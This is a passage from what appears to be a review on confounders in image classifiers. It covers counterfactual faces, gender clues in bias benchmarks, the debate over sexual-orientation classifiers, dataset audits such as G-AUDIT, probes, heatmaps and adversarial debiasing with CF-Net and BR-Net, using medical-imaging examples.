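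A generator may also change far more than the intended trait. Rodríguez and colleagues used a face-recognition network to check whether counterfactuals still resembled the original person. For smiles, 97% of DiVE's faces passed, compared with 85% from progressive exaggeration and none from the original xGEMs method. A change of gender is less informative if the face no longer resembles the same person, so this result weakens the hair-colour experiment too, although it comes from a different classifier and a later implementation of xGEMs.

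The checking classifier can also introduce errors. If it uses long blond hair to identify women, it will report a change of gender when only a man's hair has changed. Joshi and colleagues guarded against this by equalising the classifier's error rates on real photographs, but generated faces may contain combinations of traits that were absent from its training data.

One precaution is to build the checker from different data. Rodríguez and colleagues based theirs on a network trained for face recognition with about ten times as many images, which they considered less likely to share the smile classifier's biases. They also asked 20 people whether the trait a classifier was meant to detect was present in its counterfactuals. The checker's answers correlated with theirs at only 0.17 to 0.37, depending on the method, which is low for a network that stands in for human judgement. Agreement on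 gender alone may be better, because the questions covered all 40 CelebA labels and the pictures included many borderline cases.

The generator can also be trained on different data from the classifier. In an experiment with letters, Rodríguez and colleagues trained a generator on 32 characters and used it to test a classifier for 16 others, each of which appeared only in certain fonts. DiVE still found images that kept the letter but changed the classifier's answer. Small black-and-white letters are much simpler than faces, so the result shows only that the generator doesn't always need to be trained on the classifier's data.

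Subtracting an unbiased classifier's score from the biased classifier's score removes part of the generator's contribution. In the smile experiment, this leaves 5 to 16 percentage points when the target is a smile and 18 to 29 points when it is no smile. But subtraction can't help if the generator cannot produce a certain kind of face. If it could never produce a blond man, changing any man's hair to blond would turn him into a woman, and the biased and unbiased classifiers would receive the same score.

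### Changing one trait at a time

Denton and colleagues reversed the procedure. Instead of searching for any change that flips the answer, they changed a chosen trait, such as facial hair, and measured how a smile classifier responded. They found the direction in the generator's codes that best separated faces with the trait from faces without it. For a direction d<sub>a</sub> and randomly chosen codes z, the classifier's sensitivity is the average change in its score:

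$$S = \mathbb{E}_z[f(G(z + d_a)) - f(G(z))]$$

Denton and colleagues found that several traits affected a smile classifier's score. A beard should have no effect on whether someone is smiling, so a large effect from facial hair suggests a bias, whereas one from mouth shape would not.

The method avoids trivial counterfactuals, but it depends even more on how cleanly the generator separates traits. Smiling is correlated with many other labels in CelebA, so a direction meant to add make-up might also add a smile. Denton and colleagues therefore found each direction using faces in which smiling was equally common with and without the trait, and also balanced gender.

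They decided not to change gender because they thought this would mean altering features conventionally associated with men or women, which could reinforce the idea that everyone should look that way. They recommend changing only observable features, such as a beard. This also makes the result easier to interpret, because a change of "gender" in a generated face might consist of longer hair, make-up, a different jaw or all three.

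### Clues to gender outside the face

The same problem affects the datasets that researchers use to measure gender bias. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four collections of everyday photographs of people. They reduced each picture to a single kind of information and trained a network to predict the gender label from it. They shrank the picture to 8 by 8 pixels to test colour and kept only the brightness to test lighting. They used a list of the objects a detector had found to test objects, and blacked out the person to test the background. Each dataset had equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would score 50%.

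| Benchmark | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

Objects were the best clue in every dataset. Some may have been clothes or bags the person was wearing or carrying, so the object list might partly reflect how people present themselves. The colour pictures also included the person. The person's appearance affects the background result less, although the size and shape of the blacked-out area could provide some information.

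These links matter when researchers test vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In one common test, researchers ask questions such as "Can this person become a teacher?" and compare how often the model answers "yes" for men and for women. A gap might be due to the person's gender or to the places and objects that appear with men and women in the pictures.

Hirota and colleagues made small changes to the pictures, checked that these did not affect people's ability to recognise gender, and repeated the test. For the model LLaVA-OneVision, hiding 10% of the objects changed the gap by an average of 20%, and slightly blurring the backgrounds changed it by 166% on COCO-gender. Hiding objects in FACET moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased model tested to the second most biased. Changing the lighting, the weakest clue to gender, had little effect.

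The percentages may exaggerate the underlying changes because they are relative to the original gap. If a model outputs "yes" one percentage point more often for men, a shift of 166% is a change of 1.66 points. Hirota and colleagues excluded gaps below half a point for this reason, but some small gaps remained. The strength of a clue also correlated weakly with its effect, at 0.31 for models that generate answers and 0.54 for those that match pictures to text. The changes in ranking are more worrying for anyone who uses these benchmarks to choose a model.

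Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark without such clues, since nobody can label and balance every colour and background. They recommend reporting how much a bias score shifts when the pictures change, and they suggest combining the two numbers:

$$\text{bias} \times (1 + \alpha\Delta)$$

Here Δ is the average relative shift and α is its weight. They consider a model with a bias of 0.05 and a shift of 10% more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a shift of 50%. The formula ranks them this way only if α is greater than 2, so the ranking depends on the choice of α. They used only simple edits such as blurring, because generative models might have introduced their own biases.

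### Grooming or the face itself

Hair can also explain differences that seem to come from the face. Face-recognition systems tend to be less accurate for women than for men. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) matched women's photographs with men's in which hair covered nearly the same part of the image. It then compared the system's similarity scores for pairs of different women with those for pairs of different men. Matching reduced the distance between the two sets of scores, in units of their spread, from 0.51 to 0.13 in one comparison and from 0.41 to 0.09 in another. Hairstyle accounted for much of the difference, at least among the men and women who could be matched.

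A more contentious study, *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018), used photographs from a dating website. Its classifier used one picture per person to distinguish gay from heterosexual men with an AUC of 0.81, and lesbian from heterosexual women with an AUC of 0.71. Wang and Kosinski acknowledged that grooming contributed to these results, but argued that face shape did too, and that this was consistent with a theory linking sexual orientation to hormones before birth.

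Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) offered a different explanation in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight respondents differed in how often they wore make-up or glasses and in whether they had facial hair. They also argued that people hold the camera at different angles, which changes the apparent size of the jaw and forehead. A classifier could rely on these habits even if its results seemed to reflect differences in anatomy.

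In *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2019) tested parts of this explanation on new dating-site photographs. The classifiers' predictions stayed consistent when the same person changed their make-up, glasses, facial hair or head angle, which counts against the simplest version of the grooming argument. But a classifier given heavily blurred faces still did better than guessing, so some of the information was in overall colour and brightness rather than the shape of the features. People had chosen the pictures in both datasets to attract a partner. Standardised photographs, with the same lighting, camera position and grooming for everyone, would better test whether face shape contributes anything.

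## How a confounder is found in a dataset or a model

The researchers who tested hair-colour and smile classifiers already suspected gender. With a new dataset, an investigator may have a long list of recorded attributes and no particular suspect, or no records at all. The available methods depend on what the investigator has:

| What the investigator has | Method | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
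| Images, labels and attribute records | Dataset audit | A ranking of attributes by risk, before anyone trains a model |
| The same, plus a model's predictions | Group comparison, balanced test set | Accuracy in each group, and accuracy without the confounder's help |
| The same, plus the model's internal features | Probes | The attributes that the model encodes |
| A model, images and labels, but no attribute records | Heatmaps, clustered heatmaps, searches for failing groups | Regions or sets of images for a person to interpret |

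### Auditing the dataset before training

*New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (ICT&health, July 2026) reported that Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had developed a tool for finding hidden biases in medical datasets. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues describe the tool, G-AUDIT, in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025). It uses two measures, utility and detectability, as did *Data AUDIT* (2023), a forerunner for medical images.

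Utility is how much an attribute c reveals about the label y, without using the images:

$$I(c;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid c)$$

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(y | c) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The tool rescales the difference so that 0 means the attribute gives no information about the label and 1 means it determines the label.

Detectability is how well a network can read the attribute from the image. The researchers divide the dataset into parts, train a network on all but one part to predict the attribute, and apply it to the part left out. They repeat this until every image has a prediction from a network that never trained on it. They then measure detectability as the amount of information these predictions give about the true attribute.

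If the disease changes the image, a network might recognise the disease and guess the attribute from it. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train a separate attribute network for each class, so that the network can't use the disease to predict the attribute. Separating the classes would be a mistake when the label is a consequence of what the data show, as when a model predicts whether a patient will die. Suppose that injuries and infections both cause deaths but are otherwise unrelated. Among the patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had an infection, so looking only at patients who died creates a link between injury and infection that does not exist in general. The investigator has to know whether the label causes what the data show or results from it, or run the audit both with and without separating the classes.

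The team audited ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, for the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

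A photograph's height and width have nothing to do with cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic it came from. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions before training, so the networks must have picked up other traces of the source. In an example from The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic use different cameras, and the cancer clinic often places a ruler beside the lesion to track its growth. A classifier can then associate rulers and camera quality with cancer.

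For two equally common classes and an attribute with two equally common values, a utility of 0.05 means that the attribute matches the label in about 63% of cases (a match in 90% of cases gives 0.53). To measure how much harm such a link could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how often it matched the label. They trained a classifier on each version, then tested it on images in which the mark always pointed to the wrong class. When the mark's utility equaled that of year and image size, AUC dropped by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and its link with the label was completely reversed in the test images.

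The audit can't distinguish a confounder from a legitimate sign of disease, since both have high utility and high detectability, so a person with medical knowledge has to decide. It also covers only recorded attributes. In ChestX-ray14, a radiologist had to label chest drains by hand before anyone could measure their effect, although Drenkow and colleagues suggest that the audit would find such confounders automatically. And because the audit scores attributes one at a time, it can miss those that matter only in combination. In the watermark experiment by Marty and colleagues, for example, colour alone would have had no utility, although colour and the watermark together determined the label.

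### Comparing groups and retesting the model

Once a model is trained, the investigator can divide the test set by label and attribute and compare accuracy across the groups. This is the simplest way to expose a failure like the one in the invented brain scans.

The overall score says surprisingly little about a small group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculate how bad a group's result could be if all the errors fell on that group. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a model detects. If overall sensitivity is S and the group makes up a share x of the patients, the lowest possible sensitivity in the group is

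$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-S}{x}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Strictly, x should be the group's share of the diseased patients, which is the same as its share of all patients if the disease is equally common in every group. A commercial program for chest X-rays, Lunit Insight CXR, had an average sensitivity of 84% in the studies they collected, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. Sensitivity for women could therefore have been as low as 66%. In datasets that reported race or ethnicity, Asian patients typically made up 14%, and for a group of that size even zero would be compatible with 84% overall. These are limits and not estimates, but the overall score alone can't exclude them.

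Measuring a model's performance on one group reliably takes many patients. To estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within about five percentage points, Walston and colleagues calculate that a tuberculosis study needs 139 infected patients of each sex. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, the study needs about 2,800 people in total. One study with that infection rate had 1,232. By similar calculations, 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small to compare men with women.

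Even a reliable difference between groups doesn't show that the model relies on the attribute. A balanced test set gives better evidence, but making one by discarding images can remove most of the data. The smallest group in the brain-scan example had 20 people, so four equal groups would leave only 80 of the 1,000 scans.

A score on balanced images also needs a baseline, because a classifier that relies on a confounder can still do well on those images. Müller and Berens trained one that did. Investigators who can retrain the model or edit its features can also use shortcut testing or the matched erasure test, and those with a good image generator can use counterfactual images.

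### Probing the internal features

A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's internal features. Zhao and colleagues used one to show that their model encoded age. The usual kind, a linear probe, can use only a weighted sum of the features. If it fails, the features may still encode the attribute in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

Investigators also use probes to track how a diagnosis develops across a network's layers. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 linear probes to the part of MedCLIP that processes images, one after each of 16 blocks of layers and one at the end. Each probe predicted the disease, not the suspected confounder. The researchers plotted each probe's confidence, measured as how far its predicted probability was from 0.5. In earlier experiments with planted shortcuts, Boland and colleagues had found that noise spread over the whole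 image affected confidence in early layers, while a small red square affected it in later layers.

For pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, confidence stayed low until the 13th block. It then rose to 0.35–0.41 for patients with the disease and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among patients without pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a chest drain. Pedersen and colleagues considered this consistent with a localised shortcut, because a drain, like the red square, occupies a small part of the image.

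This evidence is limited because confidence also jumped for patients who had pneumothorax but no drain, so the late rise may partly come from the model detecting the disease. The measure also doesn't distinguish a confident "yes" from a confident "no", so higher confidence among disease-free patients with drains doesn't show that drains shifted the prediction towards disease.

The team also compared X-ray machines from two manufacturers in PadChest, a Spanish collection. For pneumothorax, confidence jumped at the third block, which might indicate a shortcut based on scanner noise. But the test set had only four positive images from one manufacturer, whose images also carried a local mark, the letter "R" in the corner. For an enlarged heart, which had far more positive cases, the curves showed no sign of a scanner shortcut.

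### Combining many detectors

In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined more than 20 detection methods into one toolkit because they reasoned that different methods find different kinds of encoding. Besides probes, the toolkit includes clustering, statistical comparisons between groups, fairness measures and searches for cases with unusually high loss. The investigator supplies a model's features, the task labels and the attribute records, and the toolkit counts how many methods flag a problem.

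The researchers first tested 12 of the methods on artificial features in which they had planted a difference between two groups. When they planted no difference, three methods still gave a false alarm every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms, but this rule would have missed a planted difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which only five methods detected. Four methods never detected the difference, however large it was, because they depend on how a model trains or predicts, which the artificial features did not reproduce.

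They then applied 13 methods to features from real images. The last column leaves out the three methods that had flagged pure noise:

| Images | Attribute | Methods raising an alarm, of 13 | Of the remaining 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, seven models | Sex | 6–8 | 3–5 |
| CheXpert, seven models | Age, race | 6–7 | 3–4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, four models | Sex | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| MIMIC-CXR, four models | Age, race | 5 | 2 |
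| CelebA, one model | Gender, through three linked labels | 10 | 7 |

On the X-rays, the linear probes detected sex but not race, while several other methods detected both. Cajas and colleagues conclude that models encode race in a less direct, nonlinear way, and that an audit using only linear probes could miss it.

That warning is reasonable, but their evidence for it is thin. Kim and colleagues predicted race with simple classifiers on a far larger set of images from MIMIC-CXR. The toolkit's test used only about 1,500 images from that collection and combined all patients who were not White into one group. Its probes may have missed race because of the small sample, the mixed group or the threshold for an alarm. The methods that did flag race are not very convincing either. Of the five that raised alarms most often on X-rays, three always flagged noise, and a fourth did so once there were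 512 features, fewer than the 768 in at least one of the X-ray models.

Counting how many methods flag an attribute also discards information. Within each X-ray model, exactly the same methods flagged age and race, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to yes-or-no thresholds that hide differences in strength. They also stress that a flag shows that the model encodes the attribute, not that it relies on it for its predictions.

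### Missing records

All the methods so far work only if someone has recorded the attribute, and published tests of medical AI often lack even basic demographic information. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age group, or race or ethnicity, and only 77 also gave the product's performance for those groups.

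The reporting gaps were largest for race and ethnicity. Only 45 studies (8%) reported how many patients belonged to each group, and eight of those also reported performance by group. Of the 453 studies where a comparison by sex made sense, 366 reported patient numbers for each sex, but only 59 of those gave separate results for men and women. Sixty-seven studies reported performance by age group, but 27 of them did not say how many patients were in each group, so a reader can't judge how certain those results are.

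Neither more recent studies nor manufacturer-sponsored studies were significantly more likely to report results by group. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the products it examined, all approved in Japan, gave performance by age, sex or ethnicity.

These figures show that outsiders can rarely check a product for themselves, though they don't measure how often the records are missing altogether, since a hospital or manufacturer may have recorded an attribute without reporting it. Reporting age, sex and race also wouldn't be enough to find a confounder such as a drain or a camera. But differences between equipment manufacturers were reported for three of the Japanese products. One system detected 65% of lung nodules on one manufacturer's machines and 69% on another's.

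### Heatmaps

Without attribute records, an investigator can ask which parts of an image affected the prediction. A heatmap answers by colouring each region according to its estimated contribution. Delzer and Bender describe one method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and works backwards. At each layer, it divides the score among the units of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. When it reaches the image, the contributions R of the individual pixels add up to the original output:

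$$f(x) = \sum_i R(x_i)$$

Heatmaps work well when the confounder occupies a small area of its own. Delzer and Bender put a watermark in the corner of celebrity photographs and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces. The heatmaps of a smile classifier trained on these pictures clearly highlighted the watermark, and for some smiling faces the mouth contributed little. Similarly, if a heatmap highlights a chest drain, a radiologist can see at once that the classifier is responding to something other than the collapsed lung.

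Age has no such location, and its signs can overlap with those of disease. If a heatmap highlights the heart, the classifier might be responding to disease or to signs of ageing, because the heatmap shows only where the evidence is. Delzer and Bender note that this problem is especially hard when several confounders spread over the whole image, such as background texture and a colour cast. Even a visible object can be difficult if its position varies. Cajas and colleagues give the example of heart monitor wires, which lie differently on every patient.

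The investigator also has to recognise what the heatmap highlights, and the watermark is easy to spot partly because the reader knows to look for it. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) warned in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that explanations of this kind can miss a confounder nobody suspects.

In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) measured what heatmaps highlight in a case where the confounder was known. For a classifier of blond hair, they outlined the hair and the face in each CelebA photograph and calculated how much each outline overlapped the hottest part of the heatmap. In the conflicting cases, the heatmap overlapped more with the face than with the hair. This supports the other evidence that such classifiers use gender. But someone who didn't know that gender was the confounder would learn only that the face mattered,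 and might suspect skin tone, make-up or eyebrows instead.

### Clustering the heatmaps

A few sensible heatmaps don't clear a model, because the images an investigator happens to inspect may not contain the confounder. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, searches a whole dataset for different patterns of evidence. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the method has four steps:

1. Make a heatmap for every image, usually at reduced size.
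2. Calculate how similar the heatmaps are to one another.
3. Group similar heatmaps into clusters.
4. Have a person inspect each cluster and work out what the classifier was using.

For heatmaps h<sub>i</sub> and h<sub>j</sub>, a common measure of similarity is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 as they diverge. The number σ sets how quickly it falls.

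In a demonstration with handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and every other digit was white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two clusters, one for images that the network classified by colour and one for those it classified by shape. An investigator can use these clusters in place of the missing attribute records.

SpRAy can also compare contributions within the network's deeper layers, where different features may occupy separate units even if they overlap in the image. It may therefore detect spread-out confounders that ordinary heatmaps miss. But in their own experiments, Delzer and Bender found that it worked poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. The problem with imbalance is serious because confounding is most harmful when conflicting cases are rare. If 99% of the zeros had been red, the white ones might have been too few to form a visible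 cluster.

### Searching for groups where the model fails

Another approach starts from the model's mistakes. If a classifier fails on blond men, its errors should share a feature, which software can look for without gender labels. Marani and colleagues describe three methods that all use a model trained to match images with text.

DOMINO converts each image into that model's features and combines them with the correct label and the classifier's prediction. It then looks for clusters of images with similar content and the same type of error, and briefly describes each cluster. Before clustering, FACTS trains a classifier with a strong penalty on large weights. The penalty limits the network to simple rules and makes it depend more heavily on the confounder, so the conflicting cases stand out. Bias-to-Text captions every image, extracts keywords from the captions of misclassified images, and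 ranks them by how much better they match those images than the correctly classified ones. For the blond-hair classifier, a useful keyword would be "man".

Marani and colleagues improved all three by first hiding the parts of each image that the classifier's heatmap did not highlight, so that the search concentrates on what the classifier used. They tested this on CelebA, Waterbirds and NICO++ (a collection of objects in different surroundings). They did not test it on medical images, and a model that can describe a man or a forest may be unable to describe a slight difference in X-ray contrast.

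A cluster of errors also doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the attribute those images share. The group may be small, difficult or mislabelled, so the investigator still has to check whether changing the attribute changes the prediction. All three methods need some labelled images in which the confounder and the label disagree. If every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain and nobody else does, a classifier that detects drains makes no errors to cluster.

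## Balancing the data and learning features independent of the confounder

Researchers who find a confounder can try to break its link with either the label or the image. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* describes the usual method for each in brain imaging. Counterbalancing selects cases so that the confounder no longer predicts the label, while confound regression adjusts the measurements to remove information about the confounder. Confound regression works poorly with neural networks, so researchers have also developed ways to train the network itself to discard this information.

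### Matching and resampling

The simplest way to balance a dataset is to pair each patient with a healthy person who has the same value of the confounder, and drop everyone left over. Zhao and colleagues created an age-matched subset of their HIV study by pairing each patient with the control closest in age. This discarded 101 controls and left 122 patients and 122 controls, with an average age of about 50 in both groups. They used the subset only for testing, because training on fewer people generally makes a network less reliable on new people.

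Matching discards more data as the link between the confounder and the label gets stronger, and in the invented brain scans it would discard most of the dataset. It also requires a recorded confounder and groups that overlap. If every patient is older than every control, no pairs can be formed, and Zhao and colleagues warn that no method using only the data can then be guaranteed to remove the bias. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, add that balancing becomes infeasible with many confounders, and that a continuous one such as age usually has to be binned first.

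Resampling keeps every image but shows the network some of them more often. If 95% of the training cases are aligned, each conflicting case has to appear 19 times as often as an aligned one to balance the two groups. This adds no new conflicting cases, so a network could still memorise the few it has. Resampling can still work well. In the experiment by Müller and Berens that linked sex to pleural effusion in 95% of chest X-rays, oversampling the rare combinations raised the AUC on test images with the reversed link from 0.46 to 0.84.

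Training a separate model for each group would also stop a classifier from using group membership. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the smallest groups may then have too little data to train a good model.

### Regressing the confounder out

Regression keeps every case and corrects the measurements instead. Rao and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which fits a linear model to each image feature. For person i, feature j and confounder c:

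$$x_{ij} = a_j + b_j c_i + r_{ij}$$

The analyst then trains the classifier on the remainders r, the variation that age does not account for. If a brain region shrinks by a steady amount each year, the remainder shows whether a person's region is large or small for their age.

This works only if the confounder acts on each feature as the model assumes. If a region shrinks slowly until age 60 and quickly afterwards, a straight-line fit leaves some age information behind. The correction can also remove part of the disease's effect, because when the patients are older than the controls, a region that only the disease affects will still appear to change with age. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) warn in *Confound-leakage* that removing confounds can itself cause leakage, giving the model information that should have been unavailable to it.

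Regression is difficult to apply to neural networks because it needs a fixed list of features, while a network builds its features from raw pixels and changes them at every training step. A developer could go back to predefined measurements. In the HIV study, a conventional classifier given 298 measurements of brain regions had a balanced accuracy of 69.5%, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary network, so the loss of accuracy would have been small, especially since part of the network's score came from age.

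Another option is to wait until training is over and then regress the confounder out of the finished features or predictions. Pfeuffer and colleagues show why this can fail. Suppose that the outcome is the sum of an image effect f(X) and a separate confounder effect h(c). A network that sees only the image learns

$$g(X) = f(X) + \mathbb{E}[h(c) \mid X]$$

The last term is the network's best estimate of the confounder's effect from the image. Regressing out the true confounder removes only the part of that estimate that correlates with the confounder, so the estimation errors remain in the prediction. For example, a network might add 0.02 to a disease score for every year of apparent age and be given a scan of a 50-year-old whose brain looks 60. If 50-year-olds' brains look their age on average, regression on true age leaves this person's score 0.2 too high. The shortcut still affects individual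 patients, even though the corrected predictions are uncorrelated with age across the sample.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training changes the features while the network is still learning them. Besides the usual feature extractor and predictor, it uses a small extra network, the adversary, which predicts the confounder from the features. Zhao and colleagues call their version CF-Net, for confounder-free neural network. Training repeats three steps:

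1. Adjust the extractor and the predictor to reduce the loss on the label.
2. Hold the extractor fixed and adjust the adversary to predict the confounder better.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and adjust the extractor to make the adversary's predictions worse.

If this succeeds, the features still predict the label but no longer give the adversary anything to work with.

If "worse" in the third step means a larger error for the adversary, training may not remove the confounder from the features, as Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019) explain in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*. Suppose the adversary correctly estimates three people's ages as 30, 50 and 70. If the extractor shifts its features so that the estimates become 130, 150 and 170, the error is enormous, but the features contain exactly as much information about age as before. The error can also grow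 without limit. The adversary can undo the shift at its next update, and the extractor can then shift the features again, so training may oscillate without removing any information about age.

Their system, BR-Net (bias-resilient neural network), uses the squared correlation between the true confounder c and the adversary's estimate ĉ instead:

$$\min_{\text{extractor, predictor}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ \ L(y,\hat{y}) + \lambda\,\text{corr}^2(c,\hat{c})$$

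The first term is the label loss, and λ sets the weight of the confounder term relative to it. Adding 100 years to every estimate leaves the correlation unchanged, so that trick no longer helps. The squared correlation stays between 0 and 1, which gives the extractor a definite target. Because a correlation describes a group of people, the algorithm calculates it over each training batch.

Correlation normally detects only linear relationships, but here the adversary can be nonlinear. Adeli and colleagues proved that if no function of the features correlates with c, the average value of c doesn't depend on the features. If c is age, the proof uses the function that gives the average age of people with the same features. This function's covariance with true age equals its own variance, so if the covariance is zero, the function must be constant. This property, called mean independence, is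 weaker than full independence because the spread of ages could still vary with the features. The proof also assumes an adversary that can represent any function, whereas theirs had a single hidden layer.

The choice of loss made a large difference on the HIV scans. Adeli and colleagues measured the dependence between features and age among the controls using squared distance correlation, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. It was 0.21 for the ordinary network, 0.22 for an adversary based on squared error, and 0.05 for BR-Net. The squared-error adversary also lowered balanced accuracy from the ordinary network's 71.6% to 64.8%, while BR-Net raised it to 74.2%.

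### Independence within a label

An adversary trained on both patients and controls pushes the features towards the strict invariance that Petersen and colleagues argued against. When patients are older than controls, the extractor can keep the adversary from predicting age only by removing some information about the disease from the features.

For confounders that are naturally tied to the disease, CF-Net and BR-Net therefore use the weaker requirement, independence within a label:

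$$F \perp c \mid y$$

The features F may still differ between patients and controls, but they must not vary with the confounder c among people who share a diagnosis y. In practice, the developer trains the adversary on people who share a diagnosis.

In their HIV study, Zhao and colleagues trained the adversary to predict age using only the controls. HIV speeds up brain ageing, so the effects of age and disease are mixed in patients, and removing the effects of age could also remove those of HIV. From the controls, the adversary can learn how the brain normally ages. Training the model against this adversary should keep the features of controls from varying with age, though nothing directly enforces this for patients.

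Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared making features independent of group across everyone with making them independent of group among people with the same label. They used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, and removed half the positive cases from one group to make the groups' disease or outcome rates more unequal. On a dataset called Dutch, independence across everyone lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the gap in error rates between groups from 0.05 to 0.31. Independence within a label kept the AUC at 0.89 and narrowed the gap to 0.03.

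Both approaches did less harm on the X-rays. For oedema, or fluid in the lungs, they lowered the AUC only from 0.84 to 0.83. The gap in error rates between men and women fell from 0.10 to 0.05 when the features were made independent of sex across all patients, and to 0.02 when they were made independent of sex among patients with the same label. Even the approach that Parikh and colleagues advise against therefore narrowed the gap. They suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from it because the methods in those studies had not removed all the demographic information. The same may be true here, since a separate network could still predict sex from the features with an AUC of 0.62. Both approaches also made the scores less well calibrated between the sexes.

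Independence within a label has another advantage. Suppose new diagnostic criteria make a disease more common in women's records without changing how it looks. Sick and healthy women each have the same features as before, so the features are still independent of sex within each label. Independence across all patients would be lost, because a larger share of women are now labeled sick.

### HIV and puberty in brain scans

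CF-Net's main test used the HIV scans, in which patients were on average six years older than controls. The last three rows of accuracy figures come from the age-matched subset, on which Zhao and colleagues tested both networks without retraining.

| | Ordinary network | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, everyone | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, age-matched | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Younger patients identified | 36.3% | 62.7% |
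| Older patients identified | 65.7% | 76.4% |
| Correlation of predicted with true age, controls | 0.95 | 0.12 |

CF-Net scored the same with and without the age difference, as expected if it no longer used age. Its improvement over the ordinary network was statistically significant on the age-matched subset but not on all participants. It still identified older patients more often than younger ones. Heatmaps showed that the ordinary network had focused on areas near the ventricles and the cerebellum, which are known markers of ageing, while CF-Net focused more on regions that earlier research had connected with HIV.

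A second experiment shows how much depends on who trains the adversary. The task was to tell the sex of 334 boys and 340 girls, aged 12 to 21, from brain scans. The two groups had similar ages, but the girls were further through puberty, with an average score of 3.41 on a development scale against 2.86 for the boys. The ordinary network often mistook less developed girls for boys. Zhao and colleagues then trained CF-Net in three ways:

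| Adversary trained on | Balanced accuracy, everyone | Balanced accuracy, matched on puberty | Less developed girls identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 90.3% | 87.3% | 68.1% |
| Boys and girls | 83.0% | 83.3% | 56.5% |
| Girls only | 85.2% | 84.3% | 58.0% |
| Boys only | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

Only the adversary trained on boys helped, and the other two made the results worse. Training on either sex would have worked in theory, but the boys covered the whole range of development while few of the girls had low scores, so an adversary trained on girls had few examples of early puberty to learn from.

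Zhao and colleagues could explain this once they had the results. A developer facing a new confounder would probably have to try each group and compare the results on matched cases, and would need enough of these cases for both choosing a group and testing the model. A sensible starting point is the group in which the confounder varies most widely.

When the label is continuous, there is no single diagnosis to hold constant. Zhao and colleagues estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays in a dataset where the boys were older than the girls. They trained the adversary on boys and girls with matched ages between 75 and 175 months, and the average error fell from 13.8 to 11.2 months. Training the adversary on all the children did not produce a similar improvement.

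### Skin shade in photographs of faces

Adeli and colleagues also tested BR-Net on a task where the confounder has no natural link with the label. The networks classified 1,253 faces as male or female, and the confounder was skin shade, measured on a six-point scale. Women are no more likely than men to have dark skin, so the adversary could train on everyone. The bias came from the networks' earlier training on ImageNet, which contains fewer people with darker faces.

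With VGG16, BR-Net raised balanced accuracy from 94.1% to 96.3% and reduced the average gap in detection rates between shades from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points. With ResNet-50, it raised accuracy from 90.7% to 94.1% and reduced the gap from 11.2 to 2.9 points.

Removing skin shade can't explain all of this improvement. Adeli and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to predict skin shade alongside gender, which encourages the features to encode shade. It reached 94.0%, with a gap of 4.2 points. Much of the gain with ResNet-50 may therefore have come from adding a second task of any kind, and discarding shade may explain only the last part of the reduction in the gap.

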